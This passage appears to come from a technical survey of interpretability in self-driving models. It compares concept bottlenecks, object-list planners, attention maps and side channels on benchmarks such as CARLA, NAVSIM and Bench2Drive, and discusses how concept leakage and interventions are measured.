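Neither check shows that the concepts influenced the prediction, but the patterns in the scores are sensible. Gaps under 10 metres went with "vehicles in close and medium proximity", and gaps over 50 metres with "a clear view" or "at night". Echterhoff and colleagues also show three motorway scenes in which the Longformer's attention, the weight it gives to each moment, changed sharply at events such as a lane change or passing a trailer. They propose using such changes to decide when to show the driver an explanation, but three scenes are too few to show how often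 the signal would be wrong.

### Later bottlenecks for control

*Exploring Latent Pathways* (Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, 2024) found higher steering errors with a much narrower bottleneck. Its network compresses each image from 46,800 values to 32 numbers, which it uses both to steer and to redraw the image. The numbers have no names, so this is not a concept bottleneck. To find out what one of them represents, the team raises and lowers it, redraws the image each time, and uses another network to identify the objects that changed.

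With the same 19-neuron steering controller, the test error was 4.67 for the compressed features and 3.22 for features from an ordinary convolutional network. Two other controllers also did worse with compressed features (4.70 against 3.17, and 6.75 against 3.38). Bairouk and colleagues attribute the higher error to a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Redrawing the image may contribute to it, since some of the 32 numbers have to encode sky and trees that do not affect steering.

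The size of the loss is uncertain here too. The team divided five hours of driving into ten segments and tested on each in turn. The errors varied so much between segments that the difference of 1.45 is smaller than its rough standard error of 1.7. The results for the convolutional networks also come from an earlier study, so differences in training may have contributed to the difference in error.

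In a University of Virginia master's thesis, *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, Peng (2025) reports a better outcome for named concepts. Peng added a concept bottleneck layer to a transformer that had already learned to drive, using concept labels generated largely by other vision models. The resulting model predicted control signals with "similar or better accuracy than the original model". Starting from a trained driving model may help, because its features already contain the information needed for steering and the new layer only has to express it through concepts. Motional, a self-driving car company, likewise reported in 2026 that its concept-based system CW-Net came within 1% of leading algorithms in driving capability, though this figure measures a whole planner's performance, not errors in steering angle or distance.

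## Driving planners: object lists against learned features

A planner chooses the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. In most driving systems it works from a list of detected objects, lanes and traffic lights, which is similar to a concept bottleneck but coarser. Researchers can measure how much errors in this list worsen driving by giving the planner the true list instead and comparing the results.

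### Boxes, lanes and light states

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that most companies run separate networks for tasks such as detecting, tracking and mapping. Its supplement adds that the planners that use their results are often if-else rules. At the intersection with the red light, the detector might output a box for each pedestrian, the stop line and the state "red". The planner does not receive the camera image, so the system has the same form as a concept bottleneck, y = f(g(x)). It can also lose accuracy in the same two ways, because the boxes can be wrong and can leave out facts.

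The boxes, however, contain much more information than yes-or-no concepts do. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) describes each vehicle with six numbers: two for position and one each for direction, width, length and speed. Twenty vehicles give 120 numbers, which capture how many vehicles there are, how far away they are and how they are moving. The numbers still leave out a flashing indicator or a driver waving the car through.

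Earlier systems used something closer to named concepts, called affordances. Renz and colleagues describe these as a few facts, such as "red light", "emergency brake" and the distance to the centre of the lane, that a network predicts from the image and passes to a rule-based planner. *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) lists results for an affordance model and for CILRS, the end-to-end model mentioned earlier, in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In dense traffic in the town used for training, both completed 42% of trips. In a new town with the same weather, the affordance model completed 9% and CILRS 38%. The list of affordances was the same in both towns, so errors in predicting them probably caused much of the drop.

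### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a planner's output with a recording. The output never moves the car, so a slightly wrong path doesn't change the next image. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, usually in a simulator. If it drifts half a metre to the left, the next image shows the road from there, and errors can build up.

Open-loop scores can be misleading. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open Loop End to End* (2024) reports that a small network given only the car's own motion, with no information about the road or other traffic, matched the best planners on distance from the recorded path and on collision rate.

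NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving, lies between the two kinds of test. *ForeDrive* (2026) explains that the planner commits to one path for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark scores the path on measures including collisions, progress and comfort. Because the other cars do not react, NAVSIM cannot show whether a planner would recover from its own mistakes. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses a second test, HUGSIM, which rebuilds real streets in 3D and moves the surrounding vehicles in response to the car.

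Most closed-loop results come from CARLA, whose main measure is the driving score. This is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. A car that completes 90% of a route with a factor of 0.7 scores 63. On long routes the factor can shrink so far that a car would score higher by stopping early, so researchers also use a normalised score that adjusts the penalty for distance.

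### Driving with true and perceived objects

Chen and colleagues trained a planner on a true map of the 64-metre square around the car, with layers for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and the three traffic-light colours. They then used this planner to teach a camera model to produce the same paths from the front camera, with no human-readable intermediate step. The table shows the percentage of successful trips in a town that neither had trained in. For comparison, it includes the simulator's autopilot, which has access to the simulator's internal state.

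| Weather and traffic | Camera model | Planner with true map | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar weather, no traffic | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Familiar weather, regular traffic | 94 | 95 | 99 |
| Familiar weather, dense traffic | 51 | 46 | 60 |
| New weather, no traffic | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| New weather, regular traffic | 62 | 93 | 99 |
| New weather, dense traffic | 39 | 45 | 59 |

In familiar weather, the camera model drove about as well as its teacher. In new weather it lost about 30 points in light or no traffic, while the planner with the true map, which contains no weather, was unaffected. Dense traffic was hard even for the planner with the true map. The map shows where other vehicles are but not how fast they are moving, which may explain part of the gap between that planner and the autopilot.

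Chen and colleagues also tried a true bottleneck with sequential training, in which one network drew the map from the camera image and a second planned from the drawn map alone. On routes without traffic, the system completed 30% to 39% of trips, compared with 100% for the camera model. A planner with the true map drives almost perfectly, so errors in the drawn map must have caused most of the failures.

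The drawn maps were quite accurate on recorded images, but in closed-loop driving, even slightly unfamiliar views produced wrong maps, and the planner failed. An open-loop test of the concepts would have missed this problem. Adding recordings in which the car strayed from its path raised the success rate to between 58% and 65%.

The comparison is less fair to the bottleneck than it looks, because the camera model had a teacher that could suggest a path for every possible turn and from any position the car got into. A camera model that learned directly from the expert's recordings completed 20% of trips in the new town and new weather, while the bottleneck trained without recordings of the car straying completed 32%. If each figure comes from 50 trips (25 routes in two kinds of weather), the bottleneck completed 16 trips and the camera model 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Still,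 these results don't suggest that the readable map made learning harder.

Renz and colleagues found a clearer advantage for object lists when they tested PlanT, which plans from a list of vehicles and the route ahead, on CARLA routes with dense traffic.

| Planner | Information about the scene | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT | true objects | 81.4 |
| PlanT | true objects, none behind the car | 72.9 |
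| PlanT | true objects without their speeds | 72.3 |
| PlanT | perceived objects | 57.7 |
| TransFuser (end-to-end) | camera and lidar features | 47.3 |
| Hand-written rules | true objects | 38.0 |

PlanT's score fell by 23.7 points when a perception module supplied its objects, only partly because of detection errors. The module could not detect vehicles behind the car and covered only 16 metres to each side instead of 30. Removing the vehicles behind the car lowers the score by 8.5 points even when all other objects are correct. In a similar planner, narrowing the side view from 30 to 19 metres lowered the score by another 10.8 points. If PlanT lost as much, detection errors would account for only about 4 points, and most of the loss would come from objects outside the module's view. This is a rough estimate, since scores varied by 5 to 7 points between runs.

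Leaving out speeds lowers the score by 9 points, a direct measure of the incompleteness loss from one missing cue. The choice of f also matters a lot. Hand-written rules given the same kind of input as PlanT got less than half its score, mainly because the car kept getting stuck.

With perceived objects, PlanT still scored 10.4 points more than TransFuser, although its perception module was based on TransFuser's. The difference is a little over twice its standard error, based on three runs of each planner. PlanT also trained on three times as much driving as the original TransFuser dataset contains, so the object list may not account for the whole difference.

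### A list that was complete until the test changed

PlanT's original object list contained no pedestrians. This mattered little in 2022, because cars drove so slowly in the older CARLA tests. A newer version required higher speeds and included harder situations, so *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) had to add pedestrians, static objects, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights to the list. A concept set that seems complete on one benchmark can therefore lack objects that a planner needs to drive safely elsewhere.

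A planner can also make bad decisions when its object list is correct. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, and PlanT 2.0 still swerved as if it were in the way. When they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, the planner ignored the obstacle. It had learned a fixed response to cones because the training routes contained so few kinds of obstacle. The readable input made this easy to discover, since moving a box is much simpler than realistically editing a camera image.

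By the end of 2025, TransFuser v6, a planner that uses cameras, lidar and radar, had overtaken PlanT 2.0 on short routes. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) tested TransFuser v6 on three CARLA benchmarks. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of up to 2 kilometres, and the Town13 routes average 12.4 kilometres.

| Planner | Bench2Drive | Longest6 v2 | Town13, trained there | Town13, not trained there |
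|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v6 (sensors) | 95.2 | 62 | 14.7 | 4.0 |
| PlanT 2.0 (true objects) | 92.4 | 74.7 | 28.6 | 13.4 |
| Rule-based expert (simulator state) | 97.0 | 73 | about 60 | about 60 |

The Town13 columns show the normalised score. On the longest routes, the planner with true objects scored two to three times as high as the sensor-based one. Perception errors have few chances to cause trouble on short routes, so near-equal scores on Bench2Drive do not mean that perception has been solved. Both planners still scored far below the expert on Town13, so true objects alone are apparently not enough to close that gap.

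Part of TransFuser's improvement came from better training examples. The expert that usually provides them reacts to pedestrians hidden from the car's cameras, which teaches a camera-based planner to brake for no visible reason. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the expert to what the sensors can detect and made it more cautious at night and in rain. Training on the new examples raised the score of an earlier version of TransFuser, otherwise unchanged, from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2. BDD-OIA has a similar problem because its labels describe whole clips.

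### Swapping the scene input

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of true objects against learned features. It swapped the inputs of two planners. PLUTO normally receives the true scene state, while VAD learns features from cameras. PLUTO's driving score fell from 64.7 with the true state to 61.4 with VAD's features. VAD's score rose from 44.3 with its own features to 48.8 with the true state.

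True information thus added 3 to 4 points, while changing how VAD learned to plan added 12. Predicting positions instead of steps between positions, giving planning errors more weight and ignoring uncertain detections raised VAD's score to 56.4 with camera features. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which the planning network's capacity limited driving performance.

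The format of the facts can matter even more than their accuracy. Diffusion Planner, another planner in *Bench2Drive-Plan*, represents each lane by 20 points. Its driving score was 37.8 when the points were spread along the whole lane and 58.8 when they were placed near the car. Two otherwise similar networks were given the true scene in different formats. The one that received a coloured picture scored 51.1, and the one that received 38 yes-or-no layers scored 41.3. A comparison between a bottleneck and an end-to-end model can easily measure differences like these instead of how much driving performance is lost by making the model readable.

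The benchmark also tests directly whether the scene state is incomplete, by adding a front camera to planners that already have the true state. If the image contains useful facts that the state leaves out, scores should rise.

| Planner | Bench2Drive: state only | With camera | NAVSIM: state only | With camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 64.7 | 62.6 | 87.9 | 89.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 58.8 | 58.1 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
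| Coloured picture | 51.1 | 48.3 | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Yes-or-no layers | 41.3 | 41.8 | 64.1 | 71.0 |
| Text description | 57.2 | 57.1 | 77.7 | 77.2 |

In the simulator, adding the camera made four of the five planners slightly worse. On NAVSIM's real streets, three improved, but only the planner with yes-or-no layers gained much. Even with the camera, it scored lower than the planner that received the scene as a coloured picture without a camera image, so the camera probably compensated more for a poor encoding than for missing facts. The two best planners gained 1.6 and 0.9 points, which more plausibly suggests an incomplete scene state, although PLUTO's camera version also trained for longer.

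Simulators may understate the incompleteness loss. In CARLA, the experts that planners imitate usually base their decisions on the simulator's own list of objects, so little else in the camera image could affect the correct answer. A human driver on a real street also responds to eye contact, brake lights and a ball rolling into the road.

### UniAD: vectors between the modules

Hu and colleagues designed UniAD to keep the familiar modules of a driving system but pass learned vectors between them instead of boxes. The system works in five steps:

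1. An image network combines several cameras into one grid of features seen from above.
2. A tracking module produces a vector, called a query, for each road user, and a mapping module does the same for lanes, dividers and crossings.
3. A forecasting module combines these vectors to predict where everyone may go. A separate vector represents the car itself.
4. Another module predicts which parts of the grid will be occupied.
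5. The planner combines the car's vector with a command such as "turn left", looks up further information in the feature grid and outputs a path.

Engineers still train the modules on labels for boxes, maps and future movements, so they can display a box for every vector. But the vector can contain information that the box doesn't, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at the road. Correcting a box by hand would not correct the corresponding vector.

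Hu and colleagues argue that vectors also reduce the effect of detection errors. In one example from the slides for *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, the planner gives weight to an object that the detector missed. A planner that received only boxes would have no information about that object. UniAD's planner can still find it because the feature grid reaches the planner without going through the detector. As a result, the displayed boxes may not explain the path.

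One readable prediction, occupancy, does affect the path directly. After the network proposes a path, an optimiser shifts it away from cells that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied, while keeping it close to the original. The optimiser runs during driving but not in training. An engineer could therefore change the path by marking a cell as occupied. This is an intervention in the concept-bottleneck sense, but it affects only the final correction.

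In UniAD's ablations, which remove modules one at a time, tracking and mapping improved the forecasts, forecasting and occupancy prediction helped each other, and both improved planning. These tests were open-loop, using nuScenes recordings. UniAD did much worse when it had to drive. It scored 38.7 on Bench2Drive in *Bench2Drive-Plan*'s comparison, and Nguyen and colleagues list it as completing only 1.4% of the Town13 routes.

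UniAD also depends heavily on perception labels. When *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) initialized UniAD with weights trained on ordinary photographs instead of driving perception, its planning error rose significantly. The paper's own planner, UAD, needs no hand-drawn 3D boxes and performed comparably even without any pre-training. This is evidence that a planner can work without the labels, but it doesn't show that labels are useless to a planner that has them.

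### Do recent planners still need perception labels?

Some planners from 2026 still train on perception labels. *UniTeD* (2026) trains on a weighted sum of errors in detection, forecasting, mapping and planning. This is the multi-task loss with boxes and lanes in place of yes-or-no concepts. Camera-based planners now score at least as well on NAVSIM as planners given the true scene state.

| Planner | Information while driving | NAVSIM v1 score |
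|---|---|---|
| Small network | the car's own motion | 65.6 |
| UniAD | cameras | 83.4 |
| TransFuser v6, without lidar or radar | cameras | 85.4 |
| The same, with extra simulated labels | cameras | 86.4 |
| PLUTO | true scene state | 87.9 |
| ForeDrive | front camera | 89.9 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | one camera | 90.2 |
| Human driver | | 94.8 |

The score for UniAD comes from *UniTeD*, and those for DriveVLA-W0 and the human driver come from *PerceptDrive* (2026). These planners differ in size, image network and training, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of perception labels. It does show that a perfect object list is no longer enough to rank first on this benchmark. The small network's low score also suggests that NAVSIM is a better test of perception than the older open-loop measures.

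Nguyen and colleagues measured the value of additional labels more directly by adding CARLA images with automatically generated perception labels to TransFuser's training. They left out the simulated driver's actions because its style differs from that of human drivers. Scores rose by one point on NAVSIM v1, from 28.3 to 31.4 on the harder NAVSIM v2, and from 7.51 to 7.76 on Waymo's test of rare situations, where human drivers score 8.10. The gains are modest, but the added images needed no manual labelling because a simulator already has the position of every object.

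### Scenes and reasoning in words

InstructDriver, the planner in *Bench2Drive-Plan* that takes a text description, is the most readable of the five. Its input describes up to ten moving road users by type, size, position and speed, along with the current lane, the speed limit, the traffic light and the distance to the stop line. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters writes out its reasoning and 16 future positions for the car. InstructDriver's driving score of 57.2 is 7.5 points below PLUTO's, but PLUTO receives data on up to 64 road users rather than ten. Text therefore seems to be a workable input for a planner when it includes numbers.

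The scene description is a bottleneck because, unless the camera version is used, the language model receives no other information about the scene. The model still has the full description when it writes the positions, so it can write them without using its written reasoning, which is therefore not a bottleneck. The benchmark includes no version without the reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much the reasoning helps.

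Camera features can also bypass the text in vision-language planners, so Alpamayo-R1's actions could change while its written rationale stayed the same. Nor do these planners clearly drive better than others. The four that *PerceptDrive* lists score between 89.1 and 90.2 on NAVSIM, about the same as ForeDrive. On Bench2Drive, SimLingo, a vision-language model that won a CARLA competition in 2024, scored 85.1, ten points below TransFuser v6.

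### Attention maps

*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020), a paper from Waymo, modifies the planner ChauffeurNet to make it more transparent without naming any new concepts. ChauffeurNet plans from a top-down picture of the scene, with detected objects drawn as boxes. The modified network divides this picture into a 50 by 50 grid and gives each cell a weight, with all weights adding up to 1. It multiplies the features in each cell by the cell's weight, combines the results into a single vector and uses that vector to predict the car's next ten positions. A heat map of the weights shows which parts of the scene contributed most.

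A useful map has to be sparse, and Kim and Bansal measure sparsity by entropy, −Σ α log α, where α is the weight at each position. The entropy is 7.8 when the weight is spread equally over all 2,500 positions and 2.3 when it is spread equally over ten. An ordinary attention layer highlighted almost everything that might matter and made the predicted path less accurate. The bottleneck's maps were much sparser, and its paths were slightly more accurate than those of the original ChauffeurNet. Kim and Bansal suggest the improvement came from focusing on the causes of the driver's behaviour.

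The accuracy result comes only from an open-loop test, in which the network predicted recorded driving. The network also needed a second path for road layout and other dense information, because forcing this through the bottleneck either blurred the attention maps or reduced accuracy. In concept-bottleneck terms, that path is a side channel, and the heat map does not cover what passes through it.

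Unlike a set of named concepts, an attention map can highlight a crossing without showing whether the network is responding to the pedestrian there, the pedestrian's speed or the painted stripes. Because the features at each position are 128 unnamed numbers, an engineer can block a position but cannot set "obstacle: person" to its correct value. In some of Kim and Bansal's failure cases, the map gave little weight to oncoming lanes at an intersection. Kim and Bansal could not tell whether the planner had neglected those lanes or the map had failed to show their influence.

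Attention is easier to interpret when it applies to a list of objects, as in PlanT, where each object has a position and a speed that people can read. Renz and colleagues tested whether PlanT's attention identifies the relevant vehicle by letting a rule-based expert react only to the vehicle with the highest attention weight. The expert kept 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it reacted only to the nearest vehicle. However, PlanT sometimes gave the most weight to a car close behind and missed the relevant one.

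## Letting extra visual information past the named concepts

A concept bottleneck can use visual information that its named concepts leave out. This happens unintentionally through leakage, when concept scores carry information about the output beyond what the concepts' names mean. Engineers can also add a side channel, a path that takes unnamed features to the output. Both can raise accuracy, but they make it harder to tell from the named concepts why the model chose an action.

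### How leakage works

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values are no help. But g can learn to score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and f can then identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

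The same could happen with "car ahead" in the earlier example, where stopping is usually right for near cars and going is usually right for far ones. Suppose g scores near cars at 0.99 and far cars at 0.90. Both count as "yes", but a flexible enough f can separate them and stop only for near cars, which raises accuracy from 81.4% to 94.2%. An engineer would see "car ahead" in both scenes, with no explanation of why the model stopped in only one.

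Joint training rewards encoding a car's distance in its concept score. Scoring far cars at 0.90 instead of 0.99 adds about 0.015 to the average concept penalty, while knowing the distance can cut the average action penalty by about 0.17. The concept penalty's weight, λ, would have to exceed 11 for the increase to outweigh the reduction, and g could then switch to a smaller gap, such as 0.99 for near cars and 0.98 for far ones.

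Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If an engineer raises the score for a far car from 0.90 to 1, f treats the car as near and stops. Heavy rain could cause the opposite error by lowering the score for a near car to 0.91.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found four main causes of leakage: too little weight on the concept loss, scores that can hold more information than the labels, an incomplete concept set, and an f too simple for the task. Removing many of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear f for a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9.

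### What yes-or-no concepts cost

Hard concepts, which can only be 0 or 1, stop this kind of leakage. Near and far cars both get the value 1, so accuracy in the example falls back to 81.4%. Havasi and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost with hard concepts on bird photographs.

| Bottleneck | Birds classified correctly | Images with every concept correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
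| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, concepts predicted one after another | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The ordinary hard bottleneck was 3.2 points less accurate than the best soft one. This may understate the loss in accuracy, because the hard models had a two-layer f and the soft ones a linear f. The soft model with λ = 0.01 almost never got every concept right, yet it classified 82.1% of the birds correctly, which suggests its concept scores were encoding the species directly.

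The bird concepts are complete, so the hard model's loss of accuracy must have another cause. Havasi and colleagues attribute it to predicting each concept separately. If g is unsure about a traffic light, it might give "red" and "green" a score of 0.5 each. Drawing hard values separately from those scores gives both colours a quarter of the time and neither colour another quarter. Predicting the concepts in sequence, each based on the earlier ones, avoids such combinations. This recovered most of the lost accuracy but increased the training time from 2.1 to 4.6 hours.

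Better concept prediction cannot make up for missing concepts. For this reason, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, and bottlenecks that limit leakage lose the most accuracy when concepts are missing. The paper proposes training a model to give the right output even after someone has corrected all its concepts, so that leaked information does not spoil such interventions.

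Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a model without leakage also cannot fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. This is less convincing, because a hard bottleneck that stops for every car makes many mistakes, but "car ahead" is still the full reason for each stop. Leakage reduces the mistakes but leaves the stated reason incomplete. For a carmaker investigating a crash, having the full reason could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

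### CBM-AUC: nine extra concepts without names

Sawada and Nakamura designed CBM-AUC (concept bottleneck model with additional unsupervised concepts) to supply the missing information openly. For BDD-OIA, it adds nine unlabelled, learned concepts to the 21 named ones. For each image, the model keeps the seven highest scores among the nine and sets the other two to zero.

A second small network looks at the same image features and produces a weight for every concept. For each action, the model multiplies the 30 concept scores by their weights and adds up the results:

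f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ(x) cⱼ(x)

In an ordinary linear f, the weights are the same for every image. Here θⱼ(x) depends on the image, so the weight on a red light can be large in one scene and close to zero in another. An added loss term penalizes large changes in the weights when the image features change only slightly.

Training must also make the unlabelled concepts describe the scene. An earlier design, the self-explaining neural network, did this by requiring a decoder to reconstruct the image from the concepts, but this took too much computation for large street images. CBM-AUC replaces the decoder with a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell whether concept scores and image features come from the same image. It can do so only if the concept scores contain information about their own image.

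| Model | Forward | Stop | Left | Right | Mean F1 | Overall F1 | Overall concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.483 | 0.431 | 0.610 | 0.661 | 0.412 |
| CBM-AUC | 0.803 | 0.751 | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.658 | 0.704 | 0.522 |
| InAction | 0.800 | 0.747 | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.694 | 0.714 | 0.565 |

CBM-AUC's mean F1 is 0.048 higher than the plain bottleneck's, and turns account for 86% of the gain. This fits the idea that BDD-OIA's concepts leave out much of what matters for turning. The closest comparison, the multi-task model with just the global branch, scores only 0.021 higher than CBM-AUC in mean F1 and the same in overall F1.

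The named concepts also became more accurate. Sawada and Nakamura, who saw a smaller improvement on birds, suggest that the extra units separate unnamed knowledge from the named concepts. "Obstacle: car" may then no longer have to also encode other information. However, Sinha and Zhang list CBM-AUC among the designs that do not prevent leakage, and its named concepts still have soft scores.

A version with no named concepts had a mean F1 of only 0.539 on BDD-OIA, so the human labels clearly help. On birds, though, the equivalent version had a slightly lower error rate than the plain bottleneck (19.1% against 19.9%). When Sawada and Nakamura replaced more and more named bird concepts with unnamed ones, CBM-AUC's accuracy barely changed. Good accuracy is not evidence that a model uses its named concepts if it does about as well without them.

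### What remains readable in CBM-AUC

Sawada and Nakamura made heat maps of the image regions that affected the unnamed concepts to see what those concepts represented. One unit responded to a traffic sign, traffic signals and the cars in front in the same image. The researchers describe such units as entangled sets of concepts that people could understand separately. If this unit made the model stop, an engineer could not tell whether the cause was a signal or a car, and could not correct the unit by setting it to a single value.

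The changing weights are a less obvious problem. If "road is clear" has a score of 0.9, it adds 4.5 to the score for "forward" when its weight is 5 and subtracts 4.5 when its weight is −5. The network that sets the weights can thus reverse the decision without changing any concept's score. The loss term that steadies the weights applies only to small changes in the features, so two quite different scenes can still have opposite weights. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) therefore counts both the weights and the unnamed concepts as part of CBM-AUC's side channel.

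An engineer can still list how much each concept contributed to a given decision, but cannot tell why it had that weight. The BDD-OIA results also do not show how much of the accuracy gain came from the nine new concepts and how much from the changing weights.

### InAction: examples of what to look for, and where

Jing and colleagues use the term "prototypes" for the visual patterns that InAction learns from the training images. There are 24 of them, six for each action. The model divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid and compares every cell with every prototype. The similarity is

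s = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

where d measures how different the cell is from the prototype and ε is a tiny constant. With ε = 0.0001, a close match with d = 0.1 scores 2.4 and a poor match with d = 5 scores 0.18.

Most earlier prototype models kept only the best match anywhere in the image. InAction keeps all 49 scores for each prototype, so position can affect the decision. One prototype looks like a red traffic light. A match in the upper part of the image counts against going forward, but only a match in the top left corner counts against turning left. BDD-OIA's concept "traffic light is red" does not record where the light is.

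InAction adds two predictions to get its final action score. A linear layer makes the first from prototype scores and predicted human explanations, and a separate network makes the second directly from visual features. Even the linear layer's inputs are mostly prototype scores, with 1,176 of them and only 21 explanation scores. InAction can therefore choose an action without relying on the named concepts, so it is not a strict bottleneck.

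InAction's mean F1 of 0.694 is the highest in the table, but the reproduced multi-task network scored 0.689, which is practically the same. The explanations improved more clearly, from 0.501 to 0.565 in overall F1 and from 0.293 to 0.347 in mean F1.

On the PSI videos, InAction predicted the change of speed correctly 71.9% of the time from a single frame and 73.4% from 15 frames, compared with 64.3% for the multi-task network. To make labels, Jing and colleagues split the annotators' free text into segments and had a program group similar ones into 29 categories. The test set is a fifth of 110 videos, and the samples from each video overlap heavily, so InAction's lead is less certain than the number of frames suggests.

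Prototypes are easier to inspect than CBM-AUC's unnamed units because each one comes with matching image patches, but a person still has to guess what the patches have in common. Three of the prototypes that Jing and colleagues show seem to represent a red light, a vehicle on the right and a vehicle on the left. However, a prototype whose patches show a car could equally be responding to the car's brake lights.

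### Concept embeddings

Concept embedding models replace each concept's single score with a vector (a list of numbers). The network produces one vector for when the concept is present and another for when it is absent, then mixes them according to the concept's score. If "obstacle: person" scores 0.9, f receives 90% of the "present" vector plus 10% of the "absent" one. The labels train only the score, so the vectors, which change from image to image, can hold other useful information, such as the pedestrian's distance or even the colour of the traffic light.

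These models often match the accuracy of end-to-end models, but Parisini and colleagues attribute this largely to leakage. They cite a bird experiment in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. In their own tests, stronger training on the concept labels also made each vector carry more information about the other concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that concept embeddings may be less interpretable than plain bottlenecks.

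### Testing by intervention

Concept accuracy cannot show whether a model relies on its concepts. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on images of simple 3D shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other with λ at 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every output correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted scores with the true concept values, the model with λ at 0.1 lost no accuracy, but the model with λ at 0.01 lost 67 points because it had been using details in the predicted scores that the true values do not contain.

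A failed intervention is strong evidence of leakage, but a successful one does not rule it out. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrected concepts while getting much of its information from a side channel.

A side channel can also weaken the effect of correcting a named concept. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for example, an intervention changes the named concept but leaves the side channel unchanged. If an engineer corrects a false "traffic light is red", an unnamed unit that responds to signals may still push the model towards stopping. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) identifies this as a general gap in existing methods, which do not update related unnamed variables after a correction.

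Interventions can still work well when a model has a side channel. Havasi and colleagues added one made of yes-or-no units to their hard bottleneck, and on hospital data interventions worked as well as in a model trained on all the concepts. On bird images, interventions were less effective only when the model had very few named concepts.

### Removing the side channel

Another test is to disconnect the side channel and count how many decisions change. Setting its values to zero could give the model a combination of inputs absent from its training data, so Havasi and colleagues instead train a small network to predict plausible side-channel values from the named concepts alone. The model can then run with or without the extra visual information.

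They use the two modes to estimate what share of the relevant information the named concepts contain:

C = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

In the car example, "car ahead" carries 0.29 of the 0.53 bits available, which gives a score of 0.54. A low score means important concepts are missing, but a high score does not prove that the model uses the named concepts, because the side channel may contain the same information.

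Debot and Marra measure reliance on the side channel more directly with the Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of predictions that stay the same without it. By the statistical bound they use, BDD-OIA's 4,572 test images would be enough to estimate the score to within about two percentage points.

In their experiments on faces and handwritten digits, models trained only for accuracy had low scores even when the named concepts were sufficient and f was flexible enough to use them. A side channel therefore does not automatically carry only what the concepts leave out.

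Penalising decisions that depend on the side channel reduced this dependence, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. In one model that judged whether a face looked young, accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%, while the largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as "grey hair". The penalty worked badly when a linear f had to add two digits, because the model was accurate only when it depended on the side channel. Engineers who use such a penalty on a driving model may therefore also need a more flexible f.

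*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* takes a simpler approach and switches off the whole side channel at random during training. The model has to learn to work without it, and engineers can also leave it off after training. When Debot and Marra compared the two methods, random switching reduced reliance on the side channel less than their penalty did.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage without changing the model. For each concept, they calculate how much more the predicted score reveals about the output than the true value does:

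leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ;Y) − I(c;Y)] / H(Y))

H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the output. In the "car ahead" example, where g encodes distance as 0.99 or 0.90, this gives (0.532 − 0.290) / 0.847 = 0.29. A companion measure does the same for the information the concepts carry about one another. Across eight datasets, the first measure's correlation with the accuracy lost in interventions ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

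Such scores depend on how researchers estimate the information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of their measure, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* reports leakage scores of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores so low because it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so extra information in its concept scores would not improve the prediction. Engineers should therefore measure leakage and check whether changing the concepts changes the output.

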